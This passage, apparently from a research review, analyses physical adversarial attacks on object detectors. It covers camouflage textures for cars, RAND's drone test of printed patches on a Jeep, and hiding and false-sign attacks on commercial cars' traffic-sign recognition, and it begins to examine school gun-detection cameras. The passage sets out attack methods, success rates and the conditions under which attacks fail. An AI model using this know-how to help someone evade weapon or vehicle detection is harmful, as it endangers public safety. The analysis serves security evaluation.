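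Liu's team counted an attack as successful if it reduced the detector's confidence below 50%. They ran the simulated tests at 20 CARLA locations not used in the optimisation, viewing the car from all sides at distances of 5 to 40 m. For the physical tests, they covered a 1:18 model car in printed film.

| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to design the texture | 76.8% | 65.7% |
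| Others based on convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Others based on vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Surprisingly, success was lowest against the detectors the team designed the texture to fool. This is probably because the groups differ in difficulty, since the selection favoured unusual models over easy ones. The table therefore can't show how much less effective the attack becomes when it is transferred to new detectors, but it does show that the texture works against detectors that weren't used to build it.

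The transfer test was not completely blind, however. To choose their four detectors, Liu's team computed gradients for every model in the pool, including those they later treated as black boxes. An attacker couldn't do that with a closed commercial system. The 50% threshold, the same as in Zhang's clothing test, also makes success easier than a lower one would.

Side views were the hardest, and most earlier camouflages did much worse when the camera was level with the car and to one side, where more of the uncovered surface is visible. Liu's texture weakened least. In the simulated tests, removing the term that lowers box confidence cut the method's success rate to between 41% and 47%, and removing the term that flattens internal features cut it to between 58% and 69%.

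On the scale model, success was 9 to 11 points lower than in simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the CARLA scenes and the place where they took the photographs. They describe the physical conditions only as a range of angles, distances and environments, so it isn't clear whether the model car had the same weak side as the simulated one.

A scale model is also easier to cover than a full-size car. At 1:18, a 4.5 m car is only 25 cm long, so a few sheets of film are enough. Hull and colleagues note that covering large surfaces is expensive, and that some researchers therefore put the pattern on one small area, such as a door. Like a flat patch, however, that pattern disappears from view once the camera reaches the other side of the vehicle.

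## RAND's drone test of patches on a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could use camouflages like these in practice. They worked at RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the study. In their scenario, US forces use AI to search for a valuable enemy asset, and the enemy wants the software to miss it. Analysts review what the software reports, so they would check a false report but not a missed asset. The same is true of a school camera system with human verification. The RAND team studied only hiding and left decoys, the military counterpart of a false alarm, for later work.

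RAND finished the research in August 2021 and published it in December 2022, so the models are now old. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, and the patch method was from 2019.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Most of the printed patterns described so far came from people with full access to the model they were attacking, which is still common. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes complete knowledge of one person detector during design, and only then tests the patch on others. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge about the model helps an attacker.

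They used CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 photographs, each only 32 × 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object. Their small classifier correctly identified 73% of unaltered pictures. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 pictures that were not in its training data, varying the attacker's knowledge across five levels. An attacker without access to the model had to train a substitute and rely on attacks developed against the substitute also working on the original.

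| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 65 points | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Its training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Its architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 points | 18% |

The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers, without the values set by training. Guessing among ten labels would give 10% accuracy, so the two best-informed attackers left the classifier no better than chance. An attacker who stole the model gained only 2 points over one who built a good copy of it. An attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture lost 10 points out of 65, so secrecy alone gave the defender little protection. The one-point gap between the two middle cases is too small to show which piece of information matters more, because retraining the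 substitute from a different random start might reverse it.

The experiment was entirely digital, so the attacker could change every pixel of the image file, and the changes didn't have to survive being printed and photographed. RAND's black-box attacker also knew the ten labels and the kind of picture involved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the substitute closely resembled the target. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the attack left the target with 20% accuracy instead of 18%. A commercial gun detector trained on private footage would be much harder to copy. Physical patterns can also transfer far worse than this. Hu's YOLOv2 shirt, for example, failed completely against Faster R-CNN.

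### Filming the Jeep

For the field experiment, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The largest patches were 4 feet (1.2 m) square.

The report describes three detectors. The team had further trained one on satellite images from the xView collection, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on RAND's own drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. They designed the patches with full knowledge of these models. None of the detectors had a label for Jeeps, and the xView model often labeled the Jeep a building, but without patches all three drew a box around it in most frames.

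*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what is evidently the same test. The researchers optimised the patches to increase the detector's loss, the error that training normally reduces. Loss increases when a detector reports objects that aren't there as well as when it misses real ones, so a patch can succeed without hiding anything. In practice, the detector filled the patches with false boxes and sometimes also failed to box real objects nearby.

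The team first pasted the patches digitally into test images. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut detection rates to nearly zero on all three models. They measured average precision, which confident false detections can lower even if the detector misses nothing. The technical paper also gives recall, which measures only the share of objects found. Each cell below gives average precision and then recall, from 0 to 1, for the larger of two patch sizes.

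| Detector trained on | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (xView) | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The patch clearly hid objects from the second detector. The satellite model scored so low without the patch that its score could not fall much further. The Humvee model's precision fell sharply but its recall barely changed, so it was still drawing boxes around the Humvee, along with many false ones. This recall score allows up to 100 boxes per picture, including low-confidence ones, so a practical system may not have reported some of the correct boxes. Even so, the patch might have increased the number of alerts sent to an operator watching for any vehicle.

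### Two accounts of the printed patches

In the main report, Zhang and colleagues write that the printed patches interfered with the detectors' ability to locate the Jeep correctly, but that the effect depended on the drone's height and stopped above about 100 feet. Hartnett and colleagues, who all worked on that report too, say they could not find a single frame in which the printed patches worked as intended.

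The technical paper and the main report seem to use different standards for whether a patch works. In the technical paper, a working patch would produce false boxes on itself and suppress the detection of objects around it. The main report counts a badly drawn box as an effect. In its example from 100 feet, the detector divides the Jeep into two objects, which is an error by the usual overlap test, but anyone looking at the output would still know that something was there. Neither account describes the Jeep going undetected. They also give no success rates by height, and the drone shot most of its footage at 400 feet, so the 100-foot limit is based on examples and is not a measured threshold.

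The pattern may not have caused even the split boxes. A 4-foot sheet covers a good part of a Jeep's roof whatever is printed on it, and neither account mentions filming the Jeep under a blank one. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) did test a blank patch in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*. They placed small printed patches between a camera and a vase and compared YOLOv2's detections with those for the vase alone. Three optimised patches lowered the detection rate by an average of 54, 42 and 14 percentage points. A plain white square lowered it by 24, more than the weakest of the three.

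Hartnett and colleagues ran several checks to narrow down why the printed patches failed. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector found many false objects on the paper and none on a blank white wall, so the patterns had survived printing. Digital patches also worked when the team pasted them into the desert footage, which suggests that the surroundings didn't cause the failure. But in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached, the detector found no false objects on the patches. The team suspected that the cause was mainly the difference in scale, along with lighting.

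A more basic limitation is that the team used EOT for only one patch and did not prepare the others for changes in size. They varied that one patch's size at random between half and twice the original, and saw no improvement. Lu's team made a similar choice with stop signs in 2017 and reversed their conclusion months later, after optimising over many views. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that fuller use of EOT might have helped. They suspect that a patch that works in a wide range of real conditions would still be very difficult or impossible to make, even with far greater resources, but they call this conjecture.

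### Why the effect fades with height

A detector can respond only to the pixels that the camera records. For a pattern of width *s* that faces a camera at distance *d*, the number of pixels across it is roughly

$$n = \frac{W s}{2\, d \tan(\theta/2)}$$

where *W* is the width of the picture in pixels and *θ* is the camera's horizontal angle of view. The denominator is the width of the scene that fits into the picture at that distance. Doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across the pattern and leaves a quarter as many in total.

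Nearly all of the drone footage was 1,920 pixels wide. Neither account gives the camera's angle of view, so the table uses an assumed 75° for illustration. The table is for a 4-foot print of the smaller patch, which the team designed as a 160 × 160 pixel square.

| Drone height | Pixels across the patch | Design pixels blended into each camera pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 31 ft | 160 | 1 |
| 50 ft | 100 | 3 |
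| 100 ft | 50 | 10 |
| 200 ft | 25 | 41 |
| 400 ft | 13 | 164 |

At 100 feet, each camera pixel averages about ten pixels of the design, so any contrast among them disappears. At 400 feet, the camera records little more than a few blurred areas of colour. Zhang and colleagues explain their limit the same way, saying that above about 100 feet the camera images no longer showed the pattern clearly.

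Shrinking a patch can weaken it well before its detail is lost, because its shapes also shrink and may no longer match the features that the optimisation exploited. In one digital example, Hartnett and colleagues reduced either the patch or the picture behind it to 89.5% of its original size, and the effect vanished. Under the table's assumptions, shrinking the patch by that much corresponds to a drone climbing from 31 to 35 feet. The team optimised only one patch at random sizes. Those sizes would correspond to heights of about 16 to 63 feet, and most of the footage was filmed from higher up.

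Enlarging the patch in proportion to distance keeps *n* constant, since *n* depends on *s* divided by *d*, but the patch soon becomes impractically large. For the same camera on an aircraft at 25,000 feet, a patch would have to be 1,000 feet wide to look as large as the 4-foot one did from 100 feet. A surveillance aircraft would normally carry a longer lens, which reduces that figure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large to attach to a vehicle.

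### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

The RAND team also considered a much better attack than any they had built, one that fools the detector in 99% of frames. Video at 30 frames a second gives the detector 30 chances a second, and it gets 1% of them right. The average time between correct detections is therefore

$$\frac{1}{30 \times (1 - 0.99)} = \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

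Zhang and colleagues judged that correct detections would occur often enough for well-designed software to track a moving vehicle. Their calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which fits real video poorly. With the 86.2% success rate of Zhou's clothing, the same formula gives a correct detection about every quarter of a second.

The result is less reassuring for a gun detector, because an encounter may be short. Someone in view for three seconds appears in 90 frames. Under RAND's assumption, the chance of at least one correct detection is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

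A single detection may not raise an alarm. The handgun system of Olmos and colleagues needed five in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a detection, the average wait for five in a row would be more than ten years. Requiring several consecutive detections reduces false alarms but makes a hiding attack easier. Tracking software can instead combine detections that are seconds apart, which is why the 3.3-second figure favours the defender in RAND's scenario.

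### Cheaper ways to hide

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding attacks of this kind pose less risk to military systems than academic research implies. An attacker needs a lot of information and can't control the camera's position, and established methods that don't use adversarial patterns are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Their report also proposes defences, such as analysing each image at several scales.

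RAND's best evidence for the claim about cheaper methods comes from sound recordings. A speaker-identification system recognised 82% of voices in unaltered clips. An optimised adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate by a tenth reduced it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the optimised attack because its inventors had designed it to fool speech-to-text transcription, not speaker identification.

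Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that their Jeep test didn't compare the patches with ordinary camouflage or decoys. They argue that an adversarial patch matters only if it works at least about as well as those. For example, somebody could cover a stop sign with a bag or knock it down instead of putting a sticker on it, though they concede that this would fool some people as well as the car. The comparison was less pressing because their own patches failed, but the test doesn't show how a better patch would have done.

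The RAND team left out attacks that alter the camera's data directly, because an attacker with enough network access to do that could also do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes cyberattacks on AI systems as often more practical than adversarial examples if the attacker has access.

The argument about cheaper methods applies strongly to hiding a gun, because a pattern that fools only the software leaves the gun visible to everyone in the corridor. It has much less bearing on false alarms, which RAND did not study.

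### From a drone to a corridor camera

An indoor camera is much closer to its subject than a drone is, but the objects are also smaller. RAND's patch at 100 feet was 25 times as far away as it was wide. A surface 20 cm wide, about the length of a full-sized handgun, has the same ratio at 5 m, so it would cover the same number of pixels with the same camera. For a 40 cm board, the equivalent distance is 10 m. The pixel limit can therefore apply inside an ordinary building. However, a coarser pattern, or one optimised for a small size, could keep working with fewer pixels, so the defender can't treat 5 m as a safe distance.

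Printed patterns can work at shorter range. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including a laptop, a book and a binder, and took about 300 photographs of each. They tested the patches on the same vision-transformer classifier they had used to design them. In views within 15° of straight on, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 63% of photographs from less than 1 m, 61% from 1 to 3 m and 25% from farther away. Results were erratic at angles above 45°, where the rate was 0.2% from less than 1 m but 67% from 1 to 3 m, so the averages probably hide large differences between objects.

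Patches also become less effective with distance against person detectors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch from 3, 6 and 9 m, under five levels of light and from many angles. Average precision for detecting people rose from about 60% to 85% as the distance increased.

*PapMOT* (2025) found a limit at close range as well. It tested three 50 cm boards, at distances from 0.5 to 10 m, against software that tracks people from frame to frame. The boards were meant to create false boxes and make the software confuse one person with another. One board worked from 0.8 to 3.1 m, another from 1.2 to 4.1 m and the third from 1.1 to 3.6 m, generally only when the board was within about 15° of facing the camera.

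RAND's negative result therefore doesn't extend to a large pattern a few metres from a camera. An indoor attacker also avoids some of the desert test's difficulties, such as glare and dust, and may be able to see where a fixed camera is. But the attacker is unlikely to have the detector itself, and a commercial gun detector should be better suited to its task than RAND's lightly trained models were to the desert.

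The distance to the camera also changes as people move. Someone who walks from 10 m away to 2 m away becomes five times as tall in the picture. The farthest distance at which each of the three *PapMOT* boards worked was only 3.3 to 3.9 times the nearest.

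## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

RAND's team trained its own detectors and designed its patches with full knowledge of them. An attacker knows much less about a commercial product. Its model is secret, and other software decides what to do with each detection. Researchers have studied this problem most directly on cars, because many new cars have traffic-sign recognition. A front-facing camera films the road, a detector detects signs in the video, and the dashboard shows the driver any detected stop sign or speed limit. Researchers can therefore test an attack without access to the system's internals, by driving past an altered sign and checking what the dashboard shows.

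Wang, Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University ran the broadest test, which they presented in early 2025 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They examined whether any published attack had a general effect on cars then on sale.

### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang's team tested four car models from leading US brands. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, they listed five models, including one they had not tested. They focused on hiding attacks and chose the three that had already worked in physical tests on detectors other than those used to design them, because these seemed most likely to work on a commercial product. The three were the stop-sign attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*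 (Jia and colleagues, 2022). The team built the attacks using two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped they would transfer to the cars.

Before drawing conclusions from the car tests, the team checked that their reproduced attacks worked on academic detectors, because an attack could also fail on a car if they had reproduced it badly. An attack on a car succeeded if the dashboard did not display the correct sign. This is an event-level measure, because each approach to a sign gives one result however many frames the camera records.

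The team tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign, three times each. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both involving the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The 6.67% figure, which is 6 successes in 90 runs, describes none of the four cars well. If the successes had fallen at random among the runs, the chance of all six landing in just two combinations would be less than one in a million. Whether an attack works evidently depends much more on the car and the pattern than on luck during a particular drive. Wang and colleagues point out that the one vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition was easier to fool than the academic detectors to which researchers usually transfer these attacks.

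Each combination was tested only three times, so its true success rate is uncertain. Based on a 95% confidence interval, the true rate could be as low as 29% after three successes in three runs, or as high as 71% after three failures. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work occasionally, but frequent success is unlikely because all 84 runs outside the two successful combinations failed.

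Jia's team had earlier reported that their attack fooled a new car, a 2021 model, but a test on one vehicle could not show whether the attack would work on others. Wang's team concluded that the result, which they did not dispute, doesn't generalise to other cars.

### Signs that stay in the car's memory

While investigating why the attacks failed, Wang's team found a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once a system with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting to it, normally when the car has passed the sign. When the team showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, the car still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later.

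Storing a detected sign is useful because a lorry can block the camera's view of it for a few seconds. Storage also changes what an attacker has to achieve. A hiding attack that works in most frames will still fail if the detector recognises the sign long enough to store it, and a pattern that passes for a stop sign only briefly can leave a false sign in the car's memory.

Memorisation can't fully explain the failures. One of the four cars showed no sign of it, and every attack failed on that car too. The most obvious remaining cause is poor transfer. The manufacturer trained its own model on its own data for its own camera, and a pattern built using YOLOv5 may not affect that model.

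### Every moment, or any one

The effect of memorisation follows from basic probability. Suppose the system has *n* separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. If the moments are independent, the chance of succeeding at two of them is *p* × *p*, at three *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on. A hiding attack has to succeed at all *n*:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n$$

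An appearing attack has to succeed at only one. It fails overall only if it fails every time, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Wang's team derive the number of moments, *n*, from the car's movement. A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* in the time *t* that the system needs to store a sign. A sign that the camera can read from a distance *d* therefore gives the system about *d*/(*vt*) moments. For example, with a range of 30 m, a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and an assumed storage time of 0.1 seconds, the car covers 1.5 m in each storage time, and *n* is 20.

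| Success at each moment | Hiding attack over 20 moments | Appearing attack over 20 moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0% | 18% |
| 5% | practically 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | practically 100% |
| 95% | 36% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 82% | practically 100% |

Over 20 independent detection attempts, a hiding attack must succeed every time, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. A hiding attack that works 95% of the time at each moment therefore hides the sign on only 36% of drives, while an appearing attack that works 5% of the time succeeds on 64%. For an even chance overall, a hiding attack needs a success rate of 96.6% at each moment and an appearing attack only 3.4%. The RAND estimate of one correct detection every 3.3 seconds also assumes independence, and a gun detector that raised an alarm on a single detection would show the same asymmetry.

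Slower driving increases the gap. At 7.5 m/s the car has 40 chances to store the sign. If the moments are still independent, the hiding attack with a 95% success rate at each moment succeeds on only 13% of drives, while the appearing attack with a 5% rate succeeds on 87%.

In practice, *p* changes as the car approaches. Wang's metric therefore uses a separate rate for each stretch of road:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - g_j)$$

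Here *fⱼ* is the success rate of the hiding attack in stretch *j*, *gⱼ* is that of the appearing attack, and ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. The team's example is an attack that always fails in one of two equally long stretches and always works in the other. The usual average puts its success rate at 50%, whether it is a hiding or an appearing attack, but on the road the hiding attack would succeed 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

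When Wang's team applied this metric to published hiding attacks, one attack's rating fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and another's from 47.5% to 5.2%. A stronger attack fell only from 87.1% to 45.1%. If the success rate were the same at every moment, these drops would correspond to between four and six independent moments, a milder effect than in the example with 20. Hiding attacks transferred to an unfamiliar detector had a system-level success rate of about 13%.

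The metric also changes which improvements to a hiding attack are worth making, because raising *p* adds little to overall success until *p* is already high. According to the team, some design features that raised the old success rate by more than 20% added only about 1% at system level. The formula can explain this gap. With five moments, raising *p* from 30% to 50% increases overall success from 0.2% to 3.1%, while raising it from 75% to 95% increases overall success from 24% to 77%.

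These recalculated rates are predictions from detector tests, and Wang's team did not measure them on the road. The metric turns ratings of around 50% into 5% to 7%, and the measured rate on the cars was 6.67%, but this similarity is probably a coincidence, not confirmation. Under the metric, one would expect occasional successes spread across many combinations. On the cars, two combinations always worked and 28 never did, including all those on the car without memorisation.

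### What clustered failures do to the arithmetic

Neighbouring video frames are not independent, because the car moves only half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Conditions that last for a whole drive, such as glare, rain or the car's position in its lane, can also help or hinder the attack in every frame.

If a hiding attack succeeds at 95% of all moments and each drive has 20 moments, its chance of hiding the sign for a whole drive depends on how its failures are distributed across drives. The table also gives the result for an appearing attack that succeeds at 5% of moments, with its successes distributed like the hiding attack's failures.

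| Where the 5% fall | Hiding attack, 95% at each moment | Appearing attack, 5% at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| At the same distance on every drive | 0% | 100% |
| Independently at random | 36% | 64% |
| At random, but only on half of the drives | 56% | 44% |
| All on one drive in 20 | 95% | 5% |

The bottom row shows why correlation between failures helps someone trying to hide an object. When failures cluster in a few drives, the other drives have none. In the third row, half of the drives have no failures. In the other half, each of the 20 moments has a 10% chance of a failure, so 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of those drives have none. The average of 100% and 12% is 56%, which is the share of all drives without a failure.

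This holds more generally. Let *q* be the attack's success rate at each moment of a particular drive, and suppose that *q* varies from drive to drive but that the moments within each drive are otherwise independent. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is the average of *qⁿ* over drives, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q^n] \geq (\mathbb{E}[q])^n = p^n$$

Good drives add more to the average than bad drives take away, because *qⁿ* rises steeply as *q* approaches 1. For the same reason, the formula for appearing attacks gives too high a figure when their successes cluster.

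The top row of the table shows the opposite effect. If the attack always fails at one distance, it fails on every drive, because every drive includes that distance. Variation along the road therefore makes a hiding attack less likely to succeed, while variation between drives makes it more likely to. Wang's metric accounts for variation along the road by using separate rates for separate stretches, but it multiplies those rates as though success in one stretch were independent of success in the next. If good and bad conditions tend to persist for a whole drive, the metric will underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks.

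Zhou and colleagues tested an outfit that worked in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of clips, which suggests how large this effect can be. If the 180 frames in each clip had been independent, the outfit would have worked throughout only about one clip in 400 billion (0.862¹⁸⁰). The measured rate is about what six independent frames would give.

Clustering reduces the asymmetry between hiding and appearing attacks but can't reverse it. However the frames are related, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, so it can't work on a larger share of drives than it does at its weakest moment. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so it works on at least as large a share of drives as it does at its strongest moment. If both have the same success rate *p* at each moment, hiding works on at most a share *p* of drives and appearing on at least a share *p*. Wang's team says that hiding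 is, in theory, at least as hard as appearing. This comparison assumes equal success rates at each moment, however, and creating a convincing false sign may be harder than disrupting a real one.

### Choosing patterns for one car

An average over published attacks is also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by trying many patterns and keeping the best. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) took roughly this approach in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They worked for Harman International, a car-industry supplier, and attacked the sign recognition of one unnamed production car without access to its model.

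The team altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different number. They expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to an unknown system, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier that they had not used to create the patterns, as a stand-in for the car's system. About 100 fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the ordinary sign. The team then hand-picked signs from this group to print.

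They then put altered and ordinary signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, reading the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed altered signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap, at different speeds, lane positions and times of day. This is more evidence that an attack's success depends on the combination of pattern and car.

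The 40% isn't directly comparable with Wang's 6.67% because it applies only to signs that had survived the screening. At most about 40 of the original 1,500 candidates are known to have worked on the car. The aims also differed. Morgulis and colleagues counted no reaction from the car as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid response, whereas in a hiding test it would be a success. They also counted a sign as successful when it made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which happened unexpectedly and for reasons they couldn't determine.

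The two results are compatible. Ready-made patterns usually fail on a car they weren't selected for, but a team that screens many candidates can find some that work reliably. The Harman team screened candidates on a stand-in for the car, so they could improve their odds without repeated access to the product. The stand-in had to resemble the product closely enough, which was easier to achieve because traffic signs come from a small, standard set and many labelled photographs of them are publicly available.

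### False signs on the dashboard

UC Irvine (2025) announced Wang's work as the first demonstration that multicoloured stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. The Harman and Jia teams had already reported fooling production cars, so the novelty lies in the number of models tested. The announcement also describes attacks that make signs vanish for some vehicles and "appear out of nowhere" to others, but Wang's car tests covered only hiding signs. The claim that memorisation makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected" comes from the analysis of memorisation, and Wang did not test it on the four cars.

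*Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato et al., 2023) used a text-to-image model to produce images that detectors mistake for stop signs. A Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed images as stop signs. Some images of this kind contain the word "STOP", which may lead people to see a stop sign too. In a later survey, 68% of participants thought that images with the word showed a real stop sign, compared with 26% for images without it. Detecting a stop sign in an image that contains the word is therefore a less surprising mistake than detecting one in an abstract pattern.

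That survey comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent test on commercial cars. The team used a text-to-image model to design patterns that resemble logos or street art, optimised them against YOLOv5 and printed them as posters 60 cm square. They then drove two cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times per scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and cleared its memory, so that a sign stored on one run couldn't count on the next.

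The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. On one car it was a speed limit of 5 km/h, and on another a warning about children crossing. The posters worked both straight ahead and off to the side. The 97% rate is far higher than the hiding attacks achieved on Wang's four cars, and the theory predicts a difference in this direction. But the two studies used different attacks, cars and signs, and the newer attack transfers unusually well, so the asymmetry can't explain the whole difference.

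Ma and colleagues measured that difference in digital tests on eight detectors. Zhao and colleagues had built an appearing attack on YOLOv3, and it fooled that detector in 98.6% of cases but the other seven in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The new patterns succeeded in 42% to 100% of cases across all eight. If the detectors in commercial cars differ from YOLOv3 as much as those seven do, that would help explain why most older attacks fail on them.

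Some people may notice the new attack. Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought they saw a real sign in its images, compared with 90% for ordinary signs, and 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life. The commercial tests took place on a single sunny afternoon. In the team's outdoor tests on a detector, the false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. Ma's team argue that memorisation would raise the night-time rate to 100% at system level. If the attack had an independent 47.8% chance of working at each moment, it would have a 96% chance of working at least once in five moments. But if darkness makes the attack fail for a car's whole approach, more chances won't help.

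A false sign that appears on the dashboard may not make the car brake, and detecting it for a moment may not be enough. Ma's team drove a simulated self-driving car towards each pattern ten times. It stopped every time for the new pattern and never for three earlier ones. In a separate outdoor test, YOLOv3 detected the new pattern from up to 30 m away, but Zhao's only from about 15 m. The team think the earlier patterns took effect too late to influence the car's decision. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop. The chance that a false sign registers early enough to matter is therefore lower than the formula for appearing attacks gives, because the formula counts a sign that registers at any point.

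The evidence on false signs comes from overlapping research teams. Sato is a co-author of Wang's study, and Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, another co-author of that study, also worked on Ma's. Nobody outside these teams appears to have repeated either the Tesla test or Ma's. There also appears to be no published reply to the finding that 28 of 30 hiding combinations failed, and no newer test of hiding attacks across several commercial cars. Ma's team don't report driving their two cars past an ordinary poster of the same size, which would have shown how often those systems display a nonexistent sign when there is no attack.

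## Gun-detection cameras in schools: how they work and fail without an attacker

Gun-detection cameras in schools can miss a gun in plain view, and they often report harmless objects as guns, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Like traffic-sign recognition in cars, the detector is a commercial product, and other steps follow each detection. In a school, people carry out most of those steps, and armed police may arrive at the end.

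### From the camera to the police

Gun-detection software usually runs on a school's existing security cameras. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), a survey of the state's 24 school districts, describes the software as detecting only "brandished" weapons, meaning ones the camera can see. Four districts used it by October 2025, and six more were considering it. Two districts gave prices, which averaged about $3,000 per school for setup, plus $100 to $300 a year per camera. The survey found that districts typically run the software on only some of a school's cameras, and the annual fee gives them a reason to do so.

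The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reports that Omnilert's software searches each video frame for people and the objects around them. If that reporter's summary is technically accurate, the software may depend partly on finding the person, as do the designs that adversarial clothing could affect.

The software raises an alert when a box's confidence score exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more guns but also more phones and umbrellas. Omnilert appears to prefer a low threshold. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the company says its system sends "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

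A person then checks the alert. The Maryland Center for School Safety considers this step essential for every alert because no system identifies weapons with complete accuracy. The two best-known vendors arrange it differently. ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers in an operations centre. The company told Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software finds a gun, so they don't watch the live cameras. In systems of this kind, a confirmed alert goes automatically to the local police.

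Omnilert customers can make the final decision on an alert themselves. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). That description omits an earlier human review. After a false alarm in 2025, Omnilert said its own monitoring team had reviewed the image before forwarding it to the district.

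Most of the published figures come from the vendors. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake. The figure doesn't show how many guns the system missed or how many harmless objects it reported. Omnilert said more than 600 schools in 50 districts used its software, but that number measures sales rather than accuracy. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects.

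Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. He co-wrote a 2024 paper stressing that there is little evidence that such systems have prevented shootings.

### A morning of testing in Escondido

EUSD, a Californian school district, tested Omnilert on its own cameras and published the results in *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022). Officers carried handguns and a rifle past six cameras in Escondido, three at a site called Felicita and three at the district office. They started at 6 a.m. and had full daylight from 6:20.

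| Camera | Detections | Evaluator's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Felicita car park, first camera | None | An officer held up a weapon well within the advertised range |
| Felicita car park, second camera | 2 | Both came after the low light had passed, though an officer walked about with a rifle for a long time |
| Felicita lobby | At least 2 | None at the public entrance, which was far from the camera |
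| District office entrance | 3 | Alerts from this older camera came slowly |
| District office lobby | 7 | Many more expected, given the time the officers spent in view |
| District office gate intercom | 1 | A lower-resolution unit that the district planned to install at all its main gates |

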